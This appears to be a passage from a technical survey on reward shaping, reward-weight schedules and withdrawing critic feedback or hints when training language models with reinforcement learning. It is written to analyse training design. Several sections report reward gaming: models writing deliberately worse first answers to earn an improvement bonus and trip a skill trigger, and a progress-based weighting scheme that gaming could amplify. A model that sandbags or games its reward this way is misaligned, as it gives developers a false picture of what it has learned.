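Keeping α below 1 does not guarantee that the original ranking is preserved either. Under r1 + r2, model A from the previous section (0.6, then 0.6) beats model C (0.1, then 0.7), but with the progress bonus, C overtakes A once α exceeds 2/3. If the original goal is r2 alone, C ties with model B (0.6, then 0.7), and any positive α breaks the tie in favour of C.

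Changing α during an episode can also leave added reward that doesn't cancel. Suppose α falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after the model has earned its added reward for the first answer but before it earns the one for the revision. The r1 terms are then +0.5r1 and −0.2r1, which leaves 0.3r1. Devlin and Kudenko's pairing uses the same α in both terms because both refer to the middle state. If α changes only between episodes, both terms automatically use the same value.

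The cancelling reward can have an effect only when each answer gets its own reward, because it adds zero when both answers share one. With separate rewards, it can change how credit is divided between the answers. For example, if the original goal is r2 and α = 1, the first answer gets r1 and the revised answer gets r2 − r1. The developer can then score a revision by its improvement while the total stays at r2.

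This works only if the update also credits the first answer with the reward that follows it. With SCoRe's discount factor of 0, the first answer would earn only r1, and training would not encourage the model to write a first answer that scores lower but leads to a better revision. The γ in the formula has to match the discount factor used in training.

Even when they match, the cancelling reward can't push a model that rarely revises towards revising more. The total reward from the first answer onwards is unchanged, and the total from the revised answer onwards differs only by αr1, which is already fixed by then. A developer who wants to encourage revision has to change the goal temporarily.

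### Reducing the bonus to zero

If α falls to zero and stays there, the final objective is the original one, but the model starts this last phase with the habits it has already learned. Suppose that after training with a large bonus, the model writes a good first answer only once in 1,000 attempts. Good first answers now get a higher reward, but only about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain one. The other groups contain no good first answer to reinforce, so the model may keep its old habit for the rest of the run.

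Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), a precedent for guidance that fades to zero. PIES leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of each action under that reward and, separately, a value based on an expert's advice. To choose an action, it adds the two values after multiplying the advice-based value by a weight. The weight starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, where C is a constant set by the designer. After C episodes, the advice no longer affects the choice.

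Behboudian and colleagues first tested PIES on a two-by-two grid, with an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent still found the best route. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, on a larger grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. However, they chose C to suit the quality of the advice. On the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A developer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way.

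PIES also has an advantage over a fading progress bonus. Its agent learns from the original reward throughout, so it has correct values it can use when the advice disappears. A language model trained with a progress bonus has no separate record of what it learned from the original reward, because the bonus and the original reward change the same parameters.

Forbes and colleagues tested something closer to a fading α. They trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare. The agents received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which was reduced steadily to zero by the middle of training. They did well at first, but their scores dropped quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The final gap to agents that kept the full bonus narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059, with 20 runs of each), but the fall within the runs is clear.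 The agents did not hold on to what they had learned with the bonus, and apparently still needed it.

Forbes and colleagues did better by correcting the bonus instead of removing it. They lowered the bonus when it would make a worse action look better than the agent's usual behaviour, and raised it when it would make a good action look worse. When they phased in this correction, the agents outscored those with the unmodified bonus (p = 0.038). The method needs separate estimates of the future task reward and the future bonus at each step. GRPO compares whole answers and provides neither estimate, so a developer would have to train value functions to use this method.

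### A judge that replaces the reward

Neither theorem covers a retrained judge that provides the whole reward, because no fixed task reward remains for the theorem to protect.

Suppose a judge gives answer X a score of 0.8 and answer Y a score of 0.6, and its replacement reverses the two scores. The change is −0.2 for X and +0.2 for Y. The theorems rule out this change, even if it is called a potential on the final state, because it depends on which answer the model wrote. Adding 0.1 to the score of every answer to a given prompt would be harmless. Doubling every score would also leave the best answers unchanged without a KL penalty, but with a fixed penalty it would let the model move further from the reference model. Developers rarely retrain a judge to make such simple changes.

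A developer can use a changing judge and keep the guarantee if a checking program scores the revised answer. The developer keeps the program's score as the task reward and uses the judge's score of the first answer only as the potential of the middle state, so the judge's mistakes cancel. Bahrpeyma describes the general approach as learning the potential instead of the reward. This method helps little with essays or medical advice, where a judge is needed because no program can score the final answer.

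*Dense Reward for Free*, by Chan and colleagues (2024), is a different kind of exception. According to Bahrpeyma, it spreads a single score for a finished text over the text's tokens and proves that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. The behaviour that is best under the original score therefore remains best, but any loophole in that score remains too. The 1999 and 2012 theorems have the same limitation, because they preserve the goal that the task reward defines, whether or not it is what the developer wanted.

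### The same best behaviour, reached faster or not at all

A guarantee that the added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged does not cover how quickly a model will approach that behaviour. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, which stores one value for each action in each state, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different values. The choice of potentials can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, since the agent has to correct any starting values that are wrong.

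In larger systems, changes to the reward that should make no difference can still affect performance. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) measurably improved agents that use neural networks by adding the same constant to every potential, although this changes the total reward only by a constant. He also cites Gupta and colleagues (2023), who identify settings in which potential-based shaping substantially harms performance.

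Forbes and colleagues saw a more extreme failure when they tried an earlier method that lets the agent collect its exploration bonus throughout an episode and then subtracts all of it at the end, so that the bonus adds nothing to the discounted total. In theory, this preserves the best behaviour, but the final deduction has to grow with the length of the episode to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, for example, a bonus from the first step would need a deduction about 23,000 times its size. In Montezuma's Revenge, these deductions became so large that the agent never scored a point. Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once, but the arithmetic explains the result well. A two-answer episode is too short for this problem to arise. Changing the reward can also destabilise training by giving the learner a moving target, which neither theorem addresses.

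### Potentials taken from the learner itself

Researchers disagree about how far the guarantee extends when the potentials come from the learner's own estimates, which change as it trains. Bahrpeyma argues that if a potential depends on the learner's internal values, the theorem applies only to an enlarged problem whose states include those values. In that case, he says, developers should not claim that the added reward preserves the best behaviour in the original task.

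An error in earlier work supports his caution. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns a potential from any advice during training. They claimed that it left the best behaviour unchanged if the potentials started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the proof. Because the potentials depended on actions as well as states, they shifted the values of different actions by different amounts at each step. These shifts came from the current potentials, so starting them at zero was not enough. With bad advice on the small grid, the agent settled on a worse route, and more exploration did not help. Correcting for the current potentials restored the guarantee, but the agent then learned more slowly even when the advice was good.

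*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses potentials that depend only on the state, each equal to η times the learner's current estimate of that state's value. These potentials stay fixed while the agent acts and change only when training updates the estimates, whereas Devlin and Kudenko's can change at every step the agent takes. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that this process converges for a learner that stores its values in a table. In the limit, every action in a state has its original value minus the same amount, so the best action is unchanged.

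The proof holds only when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The upper limit is about 0.005 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, and it can never exceed 1. In tests on 40 Atari games, the best overall value of η was about 2. Adamczyk and colleagues report faster learning, which is evidence that the method can help, but their proof doesn't cover the setting that produced it. Bahrpeyma classifies the method more favourably than his general warning would suggest. He lists it among those that preserve the best behaviour exactly, but explains that this label applies to the form of the added reward and not to a neural network trained with it.

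Part of the disagreement concerns stored episodes. Müller and Kudenko (2026) retrain their potentials periodically and recompute the rewards of old episodes, relying on the 2012 theorem. Bahrpeyma does not accept the claim as it stands. If the developer recomputes only one of the two potentials in each added reward, the potentials no longer cancel. If the developer recomputes both, the 1999 theorem applies to each new version separately. But the learner then faces a series of different problems, and neither theorem shows that the learner will converge.

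With two answers, the added reward may not cancel if the judge changes during an episode. Suppose α = 1 and one version of the judge gives the first answer 0.6, so the model earns +0.6. If a later version gives the same answer 0.4 and the developer deducts that score, the model keeps an extra 0.2, and this leftover amount varies from answer to answer. Using one version of the judge for both parts of an episode makes the two amounts cancel again, even if the judge was trained on the model's own answers.

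## Deciding when the reward weights change

A developer who plans to change the reward during training also needs a rule for when to do so. The change can come at a preset training step, when the model reaches a measured level of skill, or when its measured rate of progress rises or falls. Bahrpeyma similarly distinguishes timetables, which ignore how the learner is doing, from changes that depend on the learner's experience or measured performance.

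Changing the weights at a preset step requires choosing only one number before training. Neither noisy measurements nor the model's behavior can trigger the change too early. But the change happens at that step whether or not the model is ready, and the right step can differ greatly between tasks.

### From partial credit to all-or-nothing

Programming tasks are well suited to changing the reward at a preset step. The developer first rewards each program for the share of tests it passes, and after that step gives a reward of 1 only to programs that pass them all.

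In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this on DELTA, their benchmark of artificial programming problems. In one family of puzzles, the model writes a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. The untrained model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, failed every puzzle even with 128 attempts at each. Training with the all-or-nothing reward produced no improvement, because every answer scored 0. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised that share at first, but it levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct.

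Sun and colleagues then switched the partly trained model to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. The partial-credit stage had apparently made correct programs just common enough to reinforce. Each step used 768 programs (16 for each of 48 puzzles), so even at a success rate of 0.1%, about half of the steps would include a correct program.

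A trigger based on skill could easily have failed. For example, if the developer had waited for 5% of programs to be correct, the reward would never have changed. A trigger based on progress would have switched at about the right time, when the partial-credit score levelled off. But a rule that abandoned the new reward after 200 steps without progress would have ended the run before the jump.

Sun and colleagues found that partial credit never produced a correct program on a harder family of puzzles. They also tried training on other puzzles first, which changes the tasks but not the reward. Practice at matching patterns led to near mastery of the colour puzzles, but similarly difficult practice at comparing numbers did not.

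The same kind of switch brought no clear benefit on more ordinary programming problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 768 steps and switched rewards at step 256.

| Reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
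| Share of tests throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Share of tests, then all-or-nothing | 40.6% | 57.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared later. Li and colleagues tested only one switching point, so a better-timed switch might have helped more. The two studies are still compatible, because the DeepSeek model could learn from the all-or-nothing reward from the start, whereas the Qwen model had no successes to learn from.

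Li and colleagues also show why partial credit can mislead. In one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with a better method and a logical error scored lower. The update therefore favoured the brute-force program, which was a dead end. In 57% of the 392 problems for which the model had written no fully correct program, partial credit made at least one dead-end program more likely and at least one nearly correct program less likely. The percentage is approximate because another language model sorted the programs into these groups, but it is a good reason not to keep partial credit for longer than necessary.

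### Changing the sampling instead of the reward

A staged run can keep the same reward throughout. Tang and colleagues first train MM-ReCoder, the chart-drawing system described earlier, on revisions of a shared first answer, then on both the first answer and its revision. Each stage lasts one pass through the training data, so the timing of the switch is set in advance.

The scoring rule is the same in both stages. Switching stages changes only how the developer samples answers and which of them the update covers. SCoRe, by contrast, changes the reward between its two stages.

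Tang and colleagues compared several orders of training, using a version of the reward without a judge model. All the runs below made two passes through the data.

| Training | First answer's score | Revised answer's score | Charts improved by revision | Code repeated unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers throughout | 79.0 | 81.8 | 4.5% | 54.0% |
| Shared first answer throughout | 82.3 | 84.8 | 10.5% | 12.3% |
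| Shared first answer, then both | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |
| Both, then shared first answer | 83.6 | 85.0 | 2.9% | 46.7% |

The order matters more for revision than for the final score. Tang and colleagues explain that the starting model's revisions usually make a working chart worse, so training on both answers teaches it to repeat its code. Its answers also become less varied, leaving it few different revisions to learn from when the shared stage begins.

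In the main run, the training score had levelled off by the end of the shared stage and rose again in the next one. A trigger based on progress would probably have changed the reward weights at about the same point.

### A measured level of skill

A skill trigger changes the reward when the model passes a test. It needs held-out problems, a score that means the same thing throughout the run, and a threshold. Its advantage is that the timing adapts to how fast the model learns. *MedLoc-R1* works this way. Bahrpeyma describes Reward Training Wheels, in which a teacher program adapts the weights of extra rewards to the student's capability, but lists no formal guarantee for it.

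A threshold can be too high, as the colour puzzles show, or noise can push the score over it. If the true correction rate is 30% and the developer measures it on 200 wrong answers, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 24% and 36%. With only 50 wrong answers, the standard error doubles to about 6.5 points. A trigger based on corrections therefore becomes noisier as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to measure.

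The model can also do better on the test by giving worse first answers. When Tang and colleagues trained the first and revised answers together for one pass and added a bonus of 0.1 for any improvement, revision improved 87.5% of the charts, compared with 3.4% without the bonus. The revised answers were hardly better, scoring 84.3 instead of 83.9. The share of improved charts rose because the first answers were worse, scoring 66.7 instead of 81.8. A developer who had tied the schedule to that share would have concluded that the model had learned to revise.

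Testing on held-out problems doesn't prevent the model from making its first answers easier to repair, because it writes the first answers there too. Testing it on a fixed set of wrong answers from the starting model avoids this, but those answers become less like the model's own mistakes as it trains. Using both tests would cover more of the possible failures.

### A measured rate of progress

A progress trigger doesn't require the developer to know in advance how good the model can become. But it is even more sensitive to noise than a skill trigger, because subtracting one noisy score from another combines their errors. Slow progress is also ambiguous, since the model may have mastered the skill, be stuck, or be on a long plateau before a sudden improvement.

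*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) continually adjusts the reward based on progress. Its judge, DeepSeek-R1, scores each answer from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, including correctness, fluency and structure. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with equal weights at the start.

For each criterion, SPARD keeps a running average of the mean score, μ, and of the standard deviation, σ. Each new running value is half the latest measurement and half the previous running value. SPARD then calculates what Zhi and colleagues call the reliable performance gain:

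Q = (μ_new − 0.1σ_new) − (μ_old − 0.1σ_old)

For instance, if μ rises from 3.0 to 3.2 and σ rises from 1.0 to 1.2, Q is 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18. Zhi and colleagues include σ to filter out unreliable gains, but the formula does this only weakly. It penalises only increases in spread, so a large σ has no effect on Q if it stays the same. If σ falls while μ stays the same, Q is positive even though the average score hasn't improved.

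SPARD next multiplies each weight by an exponential of its gain and rescales the results so that the weights add up to 1:

w_new = w_old × exp(ηQ) / (sum of the same product over all criteria)

This formula gives the best trade-off between favouring criteria with large gains and staying close to the old weights. The learning rate η sets the balance. Suppose there are only two criteria, each with a weight of 0.5, and their gains are 0.1 and 0. The improving criterion's weight rises to 0.52 with η = 1, 0.57 with η = 3, and 0.73 with η = 10. With a high η, the weights respond quickly to both real progress and noise. Zhi and colleagues use η = 3 and report no results for other values, so the best setting for another run is unknown.

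If SPARD updates the weights at every step, they follow total progress since the start more closely than current progress, because the gains add up and the intermediate values cancel, as the potentials did in the previous section. This is only roughly true with less frequent updates. A criterion that gains 0.5 early and then stops improving ends up with about 4.5 times (exp(3 × 0.5)) the weight of one that has gained nothing, and it keeps a larger weight until the other catches up. The published algorithm also starts μ and σ at zero, so very early gains partly reflect how high each score already was.

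Finally, SPARD connects the reward weights to the training data, which Zhi and colleagues divide into code, factual questions, text rewriting and creative writing. For each criterion in each category, it measures how far the scores of answers to the same prompt typically lie from their average. A wide spread means the category offers clear contrasts between better and worse answers on that criterion. For each criterion, SPARD turns the spreads into shares that add up to 1 across the categories, then combines the shares using the current reward weights.

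In an invented example with two categories, code gets a share of 0.88 for correctness and 0.12 for fluency, and creative writing gets the rest. If the reward weights are 0.57 for correctness and 0.43 for fluency, the target weight for code is 0.57 × 0.88 + 0.43 × 0.12, or about 0.55. After smoothing the category weights, SPARD multiplies each category's contribution to the update by its weight. This gives some categories more influence on the model without changing the mix of prompts.

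### How much the changing weights contribute

Zhi and colleagues compared SPARD with training on the same eight criteria at fixed, equal weights. Across seven benchmarks, SPARD raised the average from 48.46 to 50.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.17 to 63.69 for Qwen3-8B. Both models scored slightly lower with SPARD on one benchmark, WildBench. The smaller model's largest gain, 3 points on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, amounts to six questions out of 198. With SPARD, a 32-billion-parameter model did better in science, writing and conversation but slightly worse in coding and following instructions.

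Zhi and colleagues also removed each half of the method in turn and reported results on five of the benchmarks. Averaging those results shows how much each half contributes.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward weights, no data weighting | 55.9 | 67.0 |
| Changing reward weights only | 56.5 | 67.4 |
| Data weighting only | 57.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 58.0 | 68.9 |

In SPARD, changing the reward weights alone adds only 0.6 and 0.4 points, while weighting the data alone adds 1.2 and 1.6. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the data weighting, which leaves the reward unchanged. Changing the reward weights helped somewhat more with creative writing and conversation. But the evidence that it helps at all is weak, because the differences are small and no repeated runs are reported.

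It is also unclear whether a developer should favour the skills that are improving fastest. SPARD favours them, so a skill on which the model is stuck loses weight just as a mastered one does. Zhi and colleagues mention two methods, DRBO and MDO, that instead give priority to the lowest-scoring objectives, but they don't compare SPARD with either.

SPARD's trigger uses the scores that the model is trained to raise, so it needs no additional calls to the judge. This saves money but exposes the trigger to reward gaming. If the model finds an easy way to get high scores for structure, SPARD gives structure more weight, and the trick earns even more reward. The gains on separate benchmarks suggest that gaming did not dominate the experiments, but a safer design would calculate Q from held-out problems and a different judge.

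### A schedule for the progress bonus

This invented example combines a skill trigger with some of these precautions. Both answers share the reward r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1), and α starts at 2. Every 50 steps, the developer tests the model on 500 held-out problems and calculates c, the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects after criticism. Dividing by the number of wrong first answers instead of all 500 problems keeps c from falling merely because the model gets more problems right the first time.

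The last two columns give the rewards of models B (0.6, then 0.7) and C (0.1, then 0.7) from the earlier comparison.

| c reaches | α | Weight on r1 | Weight on r2 | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

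When c reaches 30%, α falls to 1 and the model no longer has a direct incentive to make its first answer worse. When α is below 1, a worse first answer increases the reward only if it leads to a sufficiently better revision. At α = 0.5, the revised score must rise by more than a third of the drop in the first score. At α = 0, it must rise by more than the full drop.

The risky period is therefore the beginning, when α is above 1. A model that makes easily repaired mistakes then earns more reward and also raises c, which lowers α for the wrong reason. To guard against this, the developer records first-answer accuracy at every test and immediately sets α to 1 if accuracy falls more than 5 points below its starting value. A more cautious developer would start α at 1 unless experiments showed that the larger bonus was necessary.

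Three further rules deal with noise and setbacks:

- α falls by one level only after two tests in a row reach the next threshold.
- At least 200 steps must pass between changes, except when first-answer accuracy triggers the emergency drop to 1.
- If two tests in a row are more than 6 points below the threshold for the current level, α goes back up by one level, but never above 1.

Suppose α reaches 1 at step 400, and c is 41% at step 500 and 42% at step 550. The developer has to wait until step 600, then lowers α to 0.5 if c is still at least 40%. A single reading of 37% afterwards does not change α. If c is 33% at step 750 and 32% at step 800, α returns to 1. The gap between the 40% and 34% thresholds prevents ordinary noise from switching the reward back and forth.

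The reversal rule applies only when c falls, so a long flat stretch like the one in the colour puzzles would not trigger it. Raising α again restores the old reward but does not undo the model's training under the new one. The developer should therefore save a copy of the model before each change, in case restoring the old reward doesn't bring back the lost skill.

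## Withdrawing the critic's help

The schedule at the end of the previous section lowers α to 0, where the first and revised answers count equally. Whether training should stop there depends on whether the finished model will have a critic. Suppose model D scores 0.5 on its first answers and 0.9 after criticism, while model E scores 0.75 and 0.8. D is the better choice for a programming assistant that runs its code and reads the error messages, but E is much better if people will use the first answer they get.

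This choice determines which score should dominate at the end of training. If the model will always have a critic, r2 should dominate, since E would win under the plain sum r1 + r2, by 1.55 to 1.4. If the model will work alone, r1 should dominate. The reward with a progress bonus equals (1 − α)r1 + (1 + α)r2, so the developer could make r1 dominate by lowering α past 0 to −1, which leaves only 2 × r1.

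Raising the weight on r1 does not by itself teach the model anything from the critic's comments, because the model writes its first answer before it receives them. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore look for ways to improve first answers using criticism that will be unavailable later, as comments from people usually are.

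### Training the first answer on the revision

Song and colleagues first applied GRPO to the sum of the two scores. The revised answers improved, but on most tasks the first answers were no better than after ordinary GRPO without a critic. An update from a revised answer makes that text more likely after the same prompt, first answer and comment, but does not directly make it more likely after the prompt alone.

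Their first remedy is self-distillation. The model answers, reads the comment and revises as usual, but the update treats the revised answer as if the model had written it straight from the prompt:

update = average of (r2 − r̄1) × ∇ log π(revised answer | prompt)

Here π(revised answer | prompt) is the probability that the model gives the revised answer without seeing the comment, and ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. r̄1 is the average score of the first answers to the prompt. The update makes a revision more likely as a first answer if it scores above this average, and less likely if it scores below. Song and colleagues add this update to ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers.

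GRPO would normally subtract the average score of the revised answers instead. If four first answers score 0 and their four revisions score 1, every revision then gets an advantage of 0, even though the model has just found out how to solve the problem. Subtracting the first answers' average, r̄1, gives each revision an advantage of +1. This matters more when the critic is better. If 95% of revisions are right, about 66% of groups of eight contain only right ones. The difference r2 − r̄1 resembles the gain-only reward that made first answers worse in Cho and colleagues' experiments, but here it applies only to the tokens of the revised answer, so the model isn't rewarded for a bad first answer.

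The model saw the comment when it wrote the revision, so an unbiased update would also weight each revision by its probability without the comment divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each of 500 tokens is 1% less likely without the comment, the ratio is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, and if each is 1% more likely, it is about 145. A few revisions could then dominate the update. Song and colleagues leave the ratio out and accept some bias. In their tests, versions that clipped the ratio instead of omitting it were less stable and scored lower.

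### Training the model to predict the criticism

Their second remedy, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict what the critic will write about its answer. Training maximises

J − λL, with L = −log π(comment | prompt, answer)

where J is the expected total of r1 and r2, L is summed over the comments, and λ sets the weight of the prediction task. L is small when the model would have found the critic's comment likely.

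Predicting comments does not show the model a corrected answer, so it is less obvious why first answers should improve. The main argument is that comments are informative even when every answer fails. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to get one nonzero reward, but each failure comes with a comment on what went wrong. Song and colleagues support this with a proof that predicting comments can teach the model distinctions that it would barely learn from rare rewards. The proof assumes a simplified model and a fixed distribution of answers, so it offers a plausible explanation but does not guarantee the same result in a real run.

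A model trained this way can also act as its own critic. When Song and colleagues let it comment on and revise its answers for up to five rounds, the answers improved further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Results without the critic

The model in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was Qwen3-235B. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct after training. Its last two rows show results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, after training on two collections of maths problems.

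| Task | Untrained | GRPO, first answer only | GRPO, both answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

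Both methods more than doubled the score of ordinary GRPO on the three kinds of puzzle, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems. In maths, they gained 2 to 8 points. Binary Matrix is a large exception to the claim that training on both answers does little to improve the first. Practice at revising evidently can improve first answers, as it did for Tang and colleagues' chart model, but a developer can't count on it.

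Self-distillation scored 8.80 on LitBench, a story-writing benchmark scored from 1 to 10, compared with 6.83 for ordinary GRPO. The gain was smaller on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing, where the score rose from 5.92 to 6.71. Feedback Descent, which uses criticism to improve text without changing the model's parameters, scored 8.25 on LitBench but did no better than the untrained model on the logic puzzles.

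The content of the comments mattered, since self-distillation did much worse when Song and colleagues replaced each comment with a statement of only whether the answer was correct. However, the critic has about 30 times as many parameters as the model, so some of the improvement may be knowledge transferred from a stronger model. A smaller critic might not produce gains this large.

### Learning from both answers in Critique-GRPO

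Critique-GRPO, the method behind the training step in the first section, also trains the model to produce revised answers from the question alone, but it groups them with the first answers. A shaping function then amplifies correct revisions, especially unfamiliar ones, which the model would have been unlikely to write without the criticism, and penalises incorrect revisions. Emphasising unfamiliar answers makes sense because the model has little to learn from a solution it already writes often. But it is risky when the training judge is unreliable, since a wrong revision that the judge marks correct may also be unfamiliar, and the update would then amplify the mistake.

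Zhang and colleagues report that their method's average accuracy over eight benchmarks was about 4.4 points higher than that of the best competing method for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8 points higher for Qwen3-8B. In another experiment, the model acted as its own critic during training and solved 66.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 50.0% after training with GRPO. The difference is only five problems out of 30, but it suggests that the critic need not always be a stronger model.

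Neither Critique-GRPO nor self-distillation needs a schedule for withdrawing the critic, because both train the model to give the revised answer without seeing the critic's comment. In most of their experiments, Song and colleagues also end the exchange if the model's first answer is right, so the model receives fewer comments as it improves.

### Fading hints from the prompt

Other methods help the model before it answers, so the developer has to decide when to remove the help. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, introduced RuscaRL, which uses each rubric twice. A judge scores the answers against it, and some of its criteria also appear in the prompt as hints. The share of criteria that answer i in a group of G receives is

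1 / (1 + exp(k(t − t₀))) × (G − i) / (G − 1)

where t is the fraction of training completed, t₀ is the midpoint of the fade and k sets how steep it is. In an invented case with five answers and eight criteria, the answers receive 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 criteria near the start, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 at the midpoint. Once the first factor has fallen to 0.1, they receive 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The differences within a group are deliberate, because GRPO learns nothing from answers that all score the same.

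As in self-distillation, the update uses the probability the model gives each answer when it doesn't see the hints. Zhou and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way performed about as well as OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, on 500 medical questions from HealthBench. HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so the test closely resembles the training.

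*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the timetable with a teacher, GPT-5.5, which reads the training log every ten steps and rewrites the hints for each type of task. Before adopting a new hint, the teacher compares how often the model succeeds on held-out tasks with no hint, with the current hint and with the new one. At most half of the groups receive hints, so the model also practises without them. The teacher is instructed to start withdrawing a hint once the model succeeds more than 50% of the time without it.

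The 50% figure is a rule of thumb based on how often a group contains both successes and failures. For eight attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

This is about 8% at p = 0.01, 99% at p = 0.5 and 34% at p = 0.95. A hint that raises p from 0.01 to 0.5 makes a task far more useful for training, but a hint that raises p from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the task less useful.

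The AutoScaffold team tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model succeeded on 93.9% of tasks without hints at test time, compared with a published 86.7% for the same reinforcement learning method without hints in training. Success was 86.0% when every group received hints, 79.8% when the teacher skipped the held-out check, and 78.6% with a fixed set of hints from an earlier method.

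Zhang and colleagues report that constant, fixed and unchecked hints all scored below the baseline. But the 93.9% they report for their own method weights the six task types equally, and the baseline averages only 84.6% on that basis. If the other figures also use equal weights, constant hints helped little but did not hurt. The fixed and unchecked hints did worse than no hints either way.

The teacher did not always remove the help completely. In maths, the hints were the opening parts of reference solutions. The average share of a solution shown rose from 28.7% to 33.7% in the first 100 steps, then fell to 26.7% by the end. When tested without hints, the model still averaged 62.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for a published model trained without hints.

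RuscaRL and AutoScaffold mostly change the prompt, not the reward. An answer to a given question gets the same score whether or not the prompt contained a hint. Their results are therefore weak evidence about changing the reward. They are also only indirect evidence about withdrawing a critic, because the hints come before the first answer and criticism comes after it.

### Measuring how much help the model has absorbed

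*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also adapts hints to the model while keeping the reward fixed. In its ALFWorld experiments, it adds hints for a type of task when the running success rate is below 30%, revises them between 30% and 85%, and cuts them back above 85%.

In a small side experiment, they measured how far a model had absorbed a fixed set of ten written rules. They collected 24 successful transcripts that the model had produced with the rules in its prompt, then trained one copy of the model with the rules and another without. To test a trained copy, they calculated

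gap = NLL without the rules − NLL with the rules

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the transcripts, so a lower value means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. A gap of zero would mean that the rules no longer make the successful behaviour more likely. After 50 training steps with the rules, the gap had fallen by 38.3%.

The gap could also shrink because the model had learned to ignore the rules, which would raise the NLL with the rules. The NLL without the rules therefore needs to be checked separately. It was 0.601 for the copy trained with the rules and 0.636 for the other, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55% and 53%. The copy trained with the rules seems to have absorbed only a little.

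The copy trained with rules succeeded on 23.0% of attempts when tested without them, compared with 17.7% for the copy trained without rules. Restoring the rules raised the first copy's success rate to 34.4%, so it still depended on them. The 5-point difference between the copies could be due to chance, since results varied by 6 to 8 points across five runs. The transcripts are also a narrow sample, with 16 of the 24 from a single task, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that the result applies more widely.

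Their full method gives better evidence that a model can learn to work without hints. After 150 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 80.7% of the ALFWorld tasks without hints and 79.1% with them. SkillRL, which normally keeps its hints after training, fell from 71.9% to 47.4% when Shi and colleagues removed them.

Revising the hints mattered more than supplying many of them. Success was 73.6% without hints in training, 72.9% when the developers only added hints, and 68.1% when they could add or delete hints but not revise them. Success was 77.1% when they froze the hints after step 50.

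### Signs of withdrawing help too early or too late

To time a withdrawal, a developer can compare success with and without help at regular intervals. These invented readings show what to look for.

| Success without help | Success with help | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | Too early to withdraw: 85% of unaided groups of eight would contain no success |
| 40% and rising | 70% | The model is still learning from the help |
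| 40% and flat | 97% | Withdrawal is overdue: 78% of aided groups contain only successes |
| 80% | 81% | The help no longer makes a difference |

Withdrawing the critic's help makes the task harder, so an immediate fall in the training score doesn't mean the timing was wrong. The help was withdrawn too early if success then stays low and most groups contain only failures. In that case, restoring it only for the tasks the model still fails is usually better than restoring it for every task.

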